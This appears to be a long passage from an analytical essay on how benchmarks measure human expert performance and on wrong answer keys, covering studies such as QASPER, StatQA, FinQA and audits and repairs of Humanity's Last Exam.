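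The harder version may require statistical reasoning more than medical training. In the statin example, 16% of the patients who took the drug developed the irregular heartbeat, compared with 33% of the others, and the abstract gives a p-value of 0.005, meaning that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Someone who understands that comparison can answer "yes" with very little knowledge of the heart. Jin and colleagues found that nearly all of the 200 questions they examined required reasoning about numbers. In three quarters of them, the abstract also put the numbers into words, for example by calling a rate "significantly lower". A statistician might do as well as a medical student, but PubMedQA has no non-expert group for comparison.

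The annotators' own answers also helped determine the key they were scored against. When the two annotators gave the same answer, it went into the key, so both were automatically right. When they differed, they discussed the question until they agreed, or dropped it. Their two scores imply that they gave the same answer to at least 68% of the test questions, so most of the 78.0% comes from questions on which the second annotator could not have been marked wrong. Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the key's answers are wrong, but they assume that the two annotators made mistakes independently, which is doubtful because the annotators trained together.

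Each PubMedQA question is about what a particular paper found, so it is narrower than the questions on which physicians disagree about the correct answer. Without the abstract, it becomes much broader. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes a version called PubMedQA*, 500 questions without abstracts, for which an AI system has to find evidence elsewhere. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI systems, uses the version with the abstract. The 78.0% human score applies only when participants are given the abstract without its conclusion. A doctor answering the statin question from memory might give a different answer if later trials had contradicted the paper.

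### Questions about whole research papers

Finding the answer is much of the work when the text is a full paper, which can run to dozens of pages, rather than an abstract. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced QASPER, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing, a branch of machine learning that deals with text. Twenty-five people wrote the questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract, so they did not know the answers. A separate group of 51 people answered them from the full text and marked the paragraphs they had used.

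Both groups were graduate students and freelancers in the field. Anyone who wanted to answer questions first had to pass a qualifying test, and Dasigi and colleagues turned away people who knew too little about language processing or were not used to reading papers. The answerers were therefore practitioners with at least some relevant knowledge, but not necessarily established researchers.

Searching for the words of the question often fails to find the right paragraph. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tested a standard keyword search on 4,303 of the questions, and the search ranked a correct paragraph first only 22.7% of the time. For 43% of these questions, the people who answered had marked more than one paragraph. Field knowledge helps a reader know where to look and what would count as an answer. One question asks which baselines, or existing systems, the researchers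 compared their own system with. A 2021 model answered "Freebase", which is a database. A reader from outside the field could make the same mistake, because the name appears in the paper and they would not know what it refers to.

Dasigi and colleagues estimated human performance by taking test questions with at least three human answers, scoring each answer against the others and averaging the results. The practitioners' average F1 was 60.9% for their answers and 71.6% for their choice of evidence. Their answers averaged 79.0% on yes/no questions but only 39.7% on questions they answered in their own words.

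Much of that difference comes from the scoring. For a question about how a system segments text, the answer key gives "dividing documents into chunks before processing". Someone who wrote "documents are split into chunks" would be right but get an F1 of 55%. When Dasigi and colleagues judged 273 of the human answers by meaning, they found 75.8% correct, so an F1 of 60.9% does not mean that practitioners got four questions in ten wrong.

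Dasigi and colleagues call 60.9% a lower bound on human performance, partly because they compared each person's answer with two others, while an AI system is scored on its best match among all three. They also expect that expert researchers would score higher than practitioners, which is plausible, but they did not test any expert researchers. They did not test people from outside the field either, so QASPER cannot show how much a background in machine learning helps when the whole paper is available.

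The choice of measure also affects how far AI systems appear to trail practitioners. The best model that Dasigi and colleagues ran on full papers in 2021 had an F1 of 33.6%, about 27 points below the practitioners. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) judged answers by whether they matched the human ones in meaning, and reported 69% correct for its best method on 100 questions. This is about 7 points below the 75.8% for the practitioners' answers, although the questions and graders were different.

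## Questions that need outside knowledge: statistics, finance and machine learning

The experts in BIOMRC and CliCR may have led by so little because a passage can supply most of what a question requires. Many questions come without a passage, or with data but no method, and participants have to remember the missing knowledge or look it up. Experts should lead in a closed-book test. An open-book test could let non-experts catch up by looking up what they never learned, or it could widen the experts' lead, because they know what to look for and how to use it.

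Two small studies tested experts and non-experts both ways. When participants could consult reference material, the gap grew in statistics and shrank in finance.

### Choosing a statistical test

Zhu and colleagues drew 117 questions of five kinds for StatQA's six postgraduates, three of them in statistics. Some questions require a simple description, such as an average. Others are about whether two quantities are correlated, whether a column of numbers follows a particular distribution, or whether two columns are equally spread out. The rest are about whether two sets of categories are related, such as patients' sex and their type of chest pain. To answer these, statisticians use a contingency table, which counts the patients in each combination of categories.

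Each participant answered one set of questions closed-book and then a different set open-book, using a list of the methods with a note on when each one applies. The statistics students scored 23.3% closed-book and 53.5% open-book, while the others scored 18.1% and 34.5%.

Strict scoring partly explains the low closed-book scores. A participant who picks the right columns and three of the four correct tests gets no credit. The answer key also follows rules that a trained statistician might not share. It accepts all three correlation coefficients for the advertising question, which has a 200-row table, but only Kendall for a 14-row table about tree sales, although many statisticians would use Spearman on 14 rows. The open-book list describes Kendall as suited to small samples, so participants learned some of the key's conventions from it as well as some statistics.

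Zhu and colleagues published percentages for each kind of task, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Task | Answers per group | Others, closed-book | Others, open-book | Statistics, closed-book | Statistics, open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 26 | 17 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| Correlation | 17 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Distribution | 23 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| Contingency table | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
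| Variance (spread) | 24 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 116 | 21 | 40 | 27 | 62 |

(The 4 for the statistics students on distribution questions follows from their overall score.)

The list helped students from other subjects catch up with the statistics students on correlation questions. It hardly helped them on questions about contingency tables and variance, where their correct answers rose from one in 50 to two, while the statistics students' rose from none to 15.

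The participants' mistakes suggest that this is because the list of methods is most useful to someone who already knows which part of it to read. Zhu and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether the participant had chosen the wrong columns, misjudged the kind of task, or recognised the task but picked a method that did not suit the data. People most often misjudged the kind of task, and in particular mistook contingency-table questions for correlation questions. One question asks whether there is a relationship between a patient's sex and the type of chest pain. The word "relationship" suggests correlation, and the list gives several coefficients under that heading. To find the chi-square test, a reader has to notice that these coefficients are for "quantitative variables" and that sex and type of pain are categories, and then look elsewhere in the list.

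The AI models of 2024 mostly made a different mistake. They recognised the task but added methods whose conditions the data did not meet, such as a test that requires normally distributed data when, according to the table's description, the data were not normal.

The gaps between the groups are uncertain because there are so few answers. If each answer is independent, the closed-book gap is about 5 percentage points, give or take 10, so it could easily be zero. The open-book gap is about 19 points, give or take 13, so the statistics students probably had an advantage. The claim that the list multiplied expertise depends on how much the gap grew. It grew by 14 points, give or take 16, so the results are compatible with no true growth.

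Each group had only three people, so differences between individuals widen all of these ranges. The study does not report individual scores, but if people with the same training typically differ by about 8 points, the margin of error on the open-book gap rises from 13 points to about 18, and the range around the 19-point gap only just excludes zero. Everyone also took the closed-book round first, so practice may account for some of the improvement in both groups.

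AI models took the same test on 1,163 questions, with and without the list. GPT-4o, the strongest general model in the study, rose from 49.4% to 64.8%, while LLaMA-2 7B, a small model, rose only from 15.0% to 16.1%. A weak model is very different from a physics student, but in both cases the weaker test-takers gained less from the same page of advice.

### Looking up finance terms

In FinanceMath, by contrast, the average gap between experts and non-experts narrowed from 15 points to 8 once they could consult outside sources. Zhao and colleagues gave the same 50 questions to their two licensed experts and two non-experts. Working closed-book for up to three hours, or just under four minutes a question, the experts scored 76% and 70%, and the non-experts 54% and 62%. All four then used the internet and textbooks to correct their mistakes, which raised the experts' scores to 94% and 90%, and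 the non-experts' to 86% and 82%.

Both experts beat both non-experts in each round. With two people in each group, that would happen by chance one time in six, so the study is weak evidence that the experts were better and even weaker evidence of how much the gap changed.

The gap may have narrowed because the non-experts had more errors to correct, having missed 42% of the questions compared with the experts' 27%. The experts corrected about 70% of their errors and the non-experts about 62%, so the experts used the books slightly better but gained fewer percentage points. A gap in percentage points has to shrink as both groups near the top of the scale. It also has little room to open near the bottom, as in StatQA's closed-book round, where both groups failed nearly every contingency-table and variance question.

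Odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one, are less sensitive to this. In FinanceMath, the experts' odds were 2.0 times the non-experts' before the look-up and 2.2 times afterwards. In StatQA, the same ratio rose from 1.4 to 2.2. Measured this way, the gap in FinanceMath did not narrow, and the two studies' results differ much less than they do in percentages.

It is also easier to know what to look up for some questions than for others. To build FinanceMath, annotators worked through a glossary that grew to 864 finance terms, mostly from Wikipedia, and wrote a question for each term where they could. Many questions therefore contain a phrase that a non-expert can search for. One asks how a company's total liabilities change under the "proportionate consolidation method" when it raises its stake in another company to 50%. Someone who looks up the method will learn that the company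 adds its share of the other's liabilities to its own. The company owes 900 itself in the second year, and half of the other's 650 brings the total to 1,225, compared with 1,200 the year before. The question about sex and chest pain contains no such phrase, because the task is to work out that it calls for a chi-square test.

The open-book rounds also differed. StatQA's participants got new questions and a fixed list, while FinanceMath's participants could use the whole internet and retry questions they had already thought about. Zhao and colleagues do not mention a time limit for this second attempt. Participants who had misread a table or pressed the wrong key could correct the mistake without learning any finance, which probably explains some of the non-experts' 26-point improvement.

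Zhao and colleagues compare the experts' 92% average with the 60.9% scored by GPT-4o, the best model they tested, which answered each question once without looking anything up. The experts' closed-book score of 73% is the closer comparison, and it reduces the gap from 31 points to 12.

### Comparing experts without books to non-experts with them

To separate the effect of training from the effect of reference material, a study needs to score both experts and non-experts with and without that material. QUASAR has only two of these four scores, because Dhingra and colleagues let only the non-experts search.

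QUASAR's software questions are definitions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with one term removed. For example, a participant might have to supply "client-side" in a definition of JavaScript as a language used for ____ as well as server-side scripting. The expert, a developer, got 46.8% right from memory. The non-experts, at most three people, got 50.0% with a search engine that covered short extracts from the site. On the trivia questions, the expert matched the answer key exactly 54.7% of the time and the non-experts 51.5%, and their scores were almost equal when answers received partial credit for shared words.

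| Benchmark | Non-experts, closed-book | Non-experts, open-book | Experts, closed-book | Experts, open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatQA | 18.1% | 34.5% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| FinanceMath | 58% | 84% | 73% | 92% |
| QUASAR, software | not tested | 50.0% | 46.8% | not tested |

Dhingra and colleagues conclude that non-experts can match experts when they can search. That is true for these participants, but the non-experts' 3-point lead on the software questions is the benefit of searching minus the benefit of being a developer. The scores would be the same if searching added 5 points and programming experience added 2, or if they added 40 and 37. They also don't show how the developer would have done with the search engine. Dhingra and colleagues themselves warn against treating the human scores as an upper bound, because memory limited the experts' scores and the quality of the search engine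 limited the non-experts' scores.

In StatQA and FinanceMath, too, non-experts with reference material outscored experts without it, by 11 points in each case. An "expert" score is therefore incomplete unless the benchmark also reports whether the experts could look things up, which may matter more than their training. The pattern will not hold for every benchmark. GPQA's graduate-level science questions, for example, were written so that a web search would not be enough.

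### Professionals and crowd workers

The largest gaps in this group of studies come from *FinQA* and its follow-up, where finance professionals beat crowd workers by more than 40 points. For *FinQA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven people with finance backgrounds, such as accountants and business graduates, to write 8,281 questions about pages from large American companies' reports. A typical page has a table and some text. In one question, the participant has to work out how the number of employee shares that vested changed between two years, but the report gives only their total value and average value per share. The participant has to divide the total by the average for each year, then subtract.

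To get a human score, Chen and colleagues hired two more professionals and gave them 200 questions. The professionals scored 92.3% and 90.1%, an average of 91.2%. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk averaged 50.7%. The follow-up benchmark, *CONVFINQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), turned the questions into conversations in which later questions refer back to earlier ones. Professionals scored 89.4% on it and crowd workers 46.9%.

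Both papers attribute the gap to expertise, which surely explains some of it. A person who has never read a company report may not know which of three similar figures is relevant, or that a "change" in finance is usually the later year minus the earlier. But the two groups were also recruited differently. The professionals came from a freelance site where clients choose people individually. The crowd workers only had to be in the United States and have a good record on their platform, with at least 3,000 approved tasks for FinQA and 1,000 for the follow-up. Everyone earned $2 a question, and neither paper mentions a bonus for accuracy, so a crowd worker who spent one minute on each question would earn five times as much per hour as one who spent five.

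The scores suggest that some crowd workers were not trying hard or did not understand the instructions. About 59% of FinQA's questions need only one calculation, such as dividing one figure by another. Someone who got all of these right and the rest wrong would score about 59%, 8 points above the crowd workers' average.

In the conversational version of FinQA, about 35% of the questions need no calculation. One asks for a company's share-based compensation cost in 2010, and the table has a row with that name and a column for that year. If the crowd workers did as well on the remaining questions as they had on the original FinQA, they got only about 40% of these look-up questions right. Reading a number from a labelled row requires no training in accounting. However, participants also had to enter their working as a series of operations, and people who had not practised with the interface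 could have lost marks there.

The agreement between crowd workers in FinQA suggests that carelessness does not explain all their errors. Two workers answered each question and agreed around 60% of the time. Both can have been right on at most about 51% of the questions, so on at least about 9% they gave the same answer and it did not match the key. Careless people seldom arrive at the same wrong number. A shared misunderstanding, such as taking the wrong one of two similar figures, would explain these matches better, and training in finance prevents this kind of mistake.

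FinanceMath's questions depend more on specialised terms than FinQA's do, and its average solution has nearly six operations. If knowledge were the main reason for FinQA's 40-point gap, FinanceMath should have a wider one. Its closed-book gap was 15 points, measured with two non-experts who worked on the questions for up to three hours. The comparison is loose, because the non-experts' background is unknown and the benchmarks differ in other ways, but it suggests that recruitment and effort account for a good part of FinQA's gap. Testing a third group would settle the question, for instance graduates with no finance training whom the benchmark maker interviews, trains on the interface and pays for each correct answer.

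### When researchers predict results in their own field

In the cases so far, experts have scored slightly better than non-experts in the same condition. In some machine learning cases, people with the right training do no better than chance on questions about their own speciality. They have to predict which of two ideas will work, and they can't find the answer in a textbook.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. Each pair comes with a goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training, and participants say which method did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. The answer key comes from experimental results, so it does not depend on expert opinion.

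Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and assigned five to each of five topics, such as reasoning or long documents. About two thirds had published on their assigned topic and the others had read widely, so they were matched experts by almost any standard. On average, the researchers had written 19 papers and spent nine minutes on each answer. Wen and colleagues excluded answers from anyone who had already read about both methods.

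The majority view of the five researchers was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin of error on a sample this small is about 15 points either way, so the researchers might have some skill, but probably not much.

Wen and colleagues also report a higher figure of 60.0%, which they call a ceiling. To get it, they took the best researcher's score on each of the five topics and combined them. But they chose the best researchers by their scores on these same questions, so luck inflates the result. If five people each guess at random on nine questions, the best of them will average about 69%, so the 60.0% is not evidence that anyone could predict the results.

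The researchers agreed with the majority view 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a large conference. However, each person's vote counts towards the majority, so five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The researchers mostly did not know the answers, and they agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance.

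The 45 pairs were probably harder than usual. An AI system that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs scored 77% on the full test set but 64.4% (29 of 45) on these. The pairs also leave out ideas so poor that nobody would try them or write them up, and experts may be good at rejecting those. The results on these pairs therefore don't show that researchers are at chance on machine-learning results in general.

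GPT-4.1, the model underneath the AI system, scored 42.0% by itself on a sample of 600 pairs. It scored 53.0% when it could search for related papers and summarise them in full, but slightly less than it had by itself when it had only the abstracts. Training on the outcomes of past pairs raised its score to 77%. Some of the untrained scores are below chance partly because Wen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two methods, a rule they did not apply to people. Even so, training on thousands of cases with known results raised the score far more than access to the literature did. Few researchers get that much practice, since most see the outcomes of only a few dozen projects.

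### Experts who agree and are still wrong

Specialists in A/B testing did equally badly but agreed with one another much more. An A/B test shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and records which leads more of them to buy or sign up. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of running such tests to predict the results of 50. They were right 48.5% of the time, or 49.3% when they were highly confident, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50.

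Yet Cohen's kappa between pairs of participants averaged 0.53, well above the 0 that chance would produce. They had learned the same rules of thumb about what makes a good web page, and on these 50 tests the rules did not work. The study puts a number on how little the extra participants added:

effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ measures how similar their answers are, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. With n = 15 and ρ = 0.54, the result is about 1.8, so asking fifteen practitioners gave about as much information as asking two whose answers were unrelated.

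The practitioners' confidence did not indicate whether they were right, but experts in other fields have been better at recognising what they can predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers matched participants to questions by speciality, using 33 subfields, and three quarters of the participants had doctorates. The experts got about 20% right, which is better than chance but not by a wide margin. Only 40% of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options, so guessing on those would have added roughly 10 to 13 percentage points to the overall score, and guessing on the rest almost nothing.

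They also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of the time on those they rated highest. Since their overall score was 20%, they can have given the top rating to at most a quarter of the questions, and they mostly recognised that they could not predict the rest. The AI models in the study scored between 14% and 26%, but their ratings hardly separated their right answers from their wrong ones. An average of 20% does not show this difference, which matters to a chemist deciding which experiments to run.

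### Newer models, and experts who can run the experiment

The general-purpose models of early 2025 did about as badly as the human researchers when Wen and colleagues tested them. Newer models can predict some machine-learning results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, such as estimating taxi fares, and then ran the changed programs. Five current models predicted whether each change would raise or lower the score. They were right between 69% and 82% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 the most accurate. They were worse at predicting how much the score would change, and all of them underestimated the large effects.

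Bansal and colleagues did not test any people, so these figures are not evidence that the models outperform researchers. The questions were also probably easier than those in the 2025 study. Half of the changes came from prompts that asked for a plausible change that would make the score worse. A model can often get the direction right by spotting these changes, which is easier than choosing between two methods that both seemed good enough to publish.

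Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did compare current models with people, on a task closer to researchers' daily work. They recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of their assigned problems, some of them recently at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. The eight problems covered subjects such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each researcher spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the literature, then proposed experiments one at a time, using the results to decide what to try next, within a limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. An AI coding agent wrote and ran all the code for both people and models, so programming speed mattered little.

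At least two researchers attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt by any of them as the human score. This favours the researchers, because the model's score is an average over six attempts at each problem. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 needed on average less than half as much computing time as the best researcher to reach the same result, a ratio of 2.3 with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. However, the comparison rests on only eight problems, one of which the model refused to do.

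The researchers had reference material and feedback in this task, and they made real progress on problems in their own field. Predicting a result in nine minutes is a small part of their work. They use much of their knowledge after an experiment fails, and they can't do that in a benchmark that tests only their predictions.

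## Checking the answer key: what expert validators catch and miss

A specialist whose answer differs from the key is marked wrong, even if the error is in the key. Benchmark makers rely on expert validators to prevent this, but wrong keys are common. Auditors estimate that about 6% of the questions in one well-known benchmark are faulty, and they found faults in 57% of those they checked in its worst subject. For another benchmark, estimates range from 15% to 29%, depending on the subjects covered and what the auditors counted as a fault.

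### Judging an answer that someone else has written

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. If the key gives 7 as the solution of an equation, a validator can put 7 into the equation and see whether it holds. Such a simple check is rarely possible in biology and medicine. To confirm that an insect never feeds on pollen, a validator has to look for a report that it does, and if she finds none, she can't be sure she searched long enough.

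Validators usually also see a rationale, the author's explanation of why the answer is right. A rationale saves time, but it directs the validator's attention to what the author considered. An obstetrician who reads a medically correct rationale for the antibiotic question may not notice that the question omits the stage of pregnancy, which she would have needed to solve it herself.

Reading a rationale takes a few minutes, while solving a research-level question can take hours, so a validator with many questions to check has good reason to read rather than solve. She may also defer to the question's writer, who probably knows the narrow topic better. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of deference in a pilot study that checked claims in AI-written research reports. A second annotator from even a slightly different field often went along with the first. The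 fields could be as close as two branches of language-model research, one on training by trial and error and the other on searching documents.

When one validator defers to another, their agreement rises but the answer key doesn't become more accurate. If two validators each catch 60% of the wrong answers in a key and work independently, only 16% of those answers get past both. If the second always accepts the first's judgement, 40% get through, even though the validators are in perfect agreement, with a kappa of 1.

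### Why filtering for hard questions keeps wrong keys

Benchmark makers who want difficult questions often discard any that current AI models answer correctly. This raises the share of wrong answer keys among the remaining questions. Models nearly always fail a question with a wrong key, however well they know the subject, so the filter keeps it as a hard question.

Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. The models answer 90% of the 950 correctly keyed questions correctly, and they match 10% of the wrong keys by making the same mistake as the author. The filter removes every question where the models match the key, which leaves 95 questions with correct keys and 45 with wrong ones, so 32% of the remaining keys are wrong. If validators then catch half of the wrong keys and reject no correctly keyed questions, about 19% of the keys are still wrong, nearly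 four times the original share.

In general, if e is the share of wrong keys before filtering, a is the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly, and b is how often they match a wrong key:

share of wrong keys after filtering = e(1 − b) / [e(1 − b) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

The filter does more damage as models improve, because fewer sound questions survive it:

| Sound questions the models get right | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of wrong keys |
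|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 45 | 9% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 98% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

An audit of medical questions shows the same pattern. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys of 612 questions that twelve AI models had attempted. Claude answered each question itself before rating the key, and the audit flagged a key only if a second AI reviewer, instructed to defend it, also rejected it. On 94 questions, all twelve models had missed the recorded answer and at least eight had agreed on a different one. The audit flagged 59 of these (63%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed and at most six of 60 questions that every model had solved. Claude may share the other models' mistakes, which would inflate the 63%, and clinicians still need to review the flagged questions.

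Faulty marking can also make a question look hard. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates real model errors from benchmark errors, such as a wrong key or a missing assumption, and from grader errors, where the marking program rejects a correct answer. Most grader errors happen when a rule-based program does not recognise a correct formula written in a different form. A filter that relies on such a program would keep these questions too.

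### Building Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is probably the best-known benchmark built with such a filter. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, organised it. Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Phan, Gatti and colleagues describe the selection process in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), adds figures for each stage.

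Question writers first entered a question, its answer and a rationale, and the system gave the question to several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a written answer passed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that might have been a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

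The rewards also depended on passing the filter. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. If several strong models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, the question moved on to the next stage. Such agreement would normally give a question's author a reason to check the key, as NBME did when most of its best candidates chose another option.

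Even a low rate of mistakes by authors could have led to a much higher rate of wrong keys among the questions that passed. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models failed nearly all of those, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed. This is only a rough illustration, because authors could revise a question and try again, so some attempts were versions of the same question.

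The 13,000 questions then went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who chose submissions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help authors improve them. About 6,000 questions became candidates for the final set, which organisers and reviewers approved in a second round. They divided this set into 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting models that had memorised the public ones.

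These reviewers were broadly matched experts, but they weren't full validators. Phan and colleagues told them that they did not need to verify a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. The reviewers concentrated on whether a question was precise, difficult and within the guidelines. The limit is understandable, because at one hour per question, fully checking 13,000 questions would take one person more than six years of full-time work. But a five-minute review is much more likely to catch a vague question than a precise one with a wrong answer.

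After release, the organisers paid people to report errors through a programme that Scale AI closed on 21 March 2025. They also looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This filter suits a test of difficult knowledge, but it probably removed more sound questions than faulty ones. When the web contradicts the answer key, a model with search will usually be marked wrong, so the question stays.

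### Four estimates for one benchmark

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It reported that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) had answers that directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

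One of the disputed questions asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, and the rationale cites a United States standard for preparing medicines. FutureHouse read the standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials, and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. An independent expert agreed. Because the standard and the time limit are both real, a reviewer with five minutes could easily accept the rationale. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to open the standard and notice which container the limit covers.

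Another question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it may be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The question's author probably wanted an answer that models would miss, and may have gone too far to get one. A validator would need to check whether the question makes sense, as well as whether oganesson is rare.

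The benchmark's makers then checked a similar set of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%. They had also audited samples of 200 questions from the whole benchmark, which students from leading American universities solved in full. The organisers, authors and auditors discussed each apparent error until they reached a consensus. After two rounds of auditing, with corrections in between, the makers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set.

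| Auditor | Questions | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence directly conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| Benchmark's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees with the key | 25% |
| Benchmark's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement under a process with several reviewers | 18% |
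| Benchmark's makers | Sample of all subjects | Disagreement remains after discussion with the author | 15.4% |

Much of the gap comes from how many reviewers must object before a question is counted as flawed. When the benchmark's makers counted every question on which at least one expert dissented, their estimate rose from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. One objection is weak evidence of an error. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 4% of sound questions, about 12% of sound questions will get at least one objection. The makers also found cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted.

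But requiring agreement can also leave wrong answers in place, because if only one of three reviewers knows the paper that refutes an answer, the other two may outvote them. The question's author also takes part in the discussion, knows more about the topic than most reviewers, and has a stake in keeping the question. So 25% is probably too high an estimate of wrong keys, and 18% could be too low.

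The makers give two further reasons for the difference. Some questions come from their writers' own experiments, so the answers may not be in the literature or may even contradict it. This is a fair defence of individual questions, but nobody else can check them, so the answer key for these questions is only as reliable as the people who wrote them.

The other reason is that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for a source that proved the answer. One asks what adult snakeflies are known to eat, and the key is nectar, but FutureHouse found no good source for it. Most of the other options involve species from New Zealand, where, according to the author, nobody has found a snakefly. A biologist could choose nectar by elimination, while a validator who searched for papers on snakeflies and nectar would reject the key. Both would be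 doing their jobs properly, so validators need to know how participants are supposed to choose an answer.

None of the four figures exactly measures the key error rate, the share of questions whose answer key is wrong, because experts can disagree about a correct key or all accept a wrong one.

### Repairing the questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the benchmark as well as count its faults. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen AI models. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its rationale separately, and several AI models each attempted the question eight times. Internal experts then accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that both the wording and the answer were sound. They kept 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged.

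In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and AI models supplied further proposals. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals, making as few changes as possible. They repaired 1,143 questions and left 689 marked as uncertain.

Only some of the other 73% of Humanity's Last Exam had faults that affected scores, since many of the repairs changed only the rationale, which plays no part in marking. The published scores allow an estimate of how many repairs changed the question or answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on text-only questions with such a change and by 10.0 on all text-only questions, as would happen if the changed questions made up about 26% of the set. The results for the other six models imply between 24% and 29%. Some of these changes only fixed notation, so the share of wrong answers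 was lower.

One repair corrected a clear mistake in a question about a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, but the correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve begins. A neurologist who solved the question would probably have caught this straight away.

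Another correction is easier to dispute. In speculative decoding, one AI model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. But an engineer who has run this test could reasonably defend the original answer, which relies on the kind of practical knowledge the benchmark's makers wanted to include.

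Scores rose for all seven models in the published table, four of which appear here. The last column is an estimate that assumes 26% of the questions changed:

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
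| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

The corrections did not change the models' ranking on the full set. The errors had mostly lowered every model's score, so they matter more when comparing models with people, or with a fixed standard such as "expert level", than when comparing models with each other.

Once repaired, the changed questions were no harder than the others, and for Grok 4.1 they were much easier. This fits the filtering effect, since many of these questions may have entered the benchmark because their keys were wrong rather than because they were difficult. But the models' help with the repairs could produce the same pattern. If the experts adopted a wrong answer that one model proposed, other models that make the same mistake would gain marks. The published scores can't separate these explanations.

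The 689 uncertain questions show how much validation depends on finding the right experts. Zhai and colleagues limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could reproduce the answers. In engineering and the humanities, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the questions that failed the first stage still had uncertain answers. Some of these may be sound questions for which the project had no suitable expert.

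### Error rates by subject in MMLU

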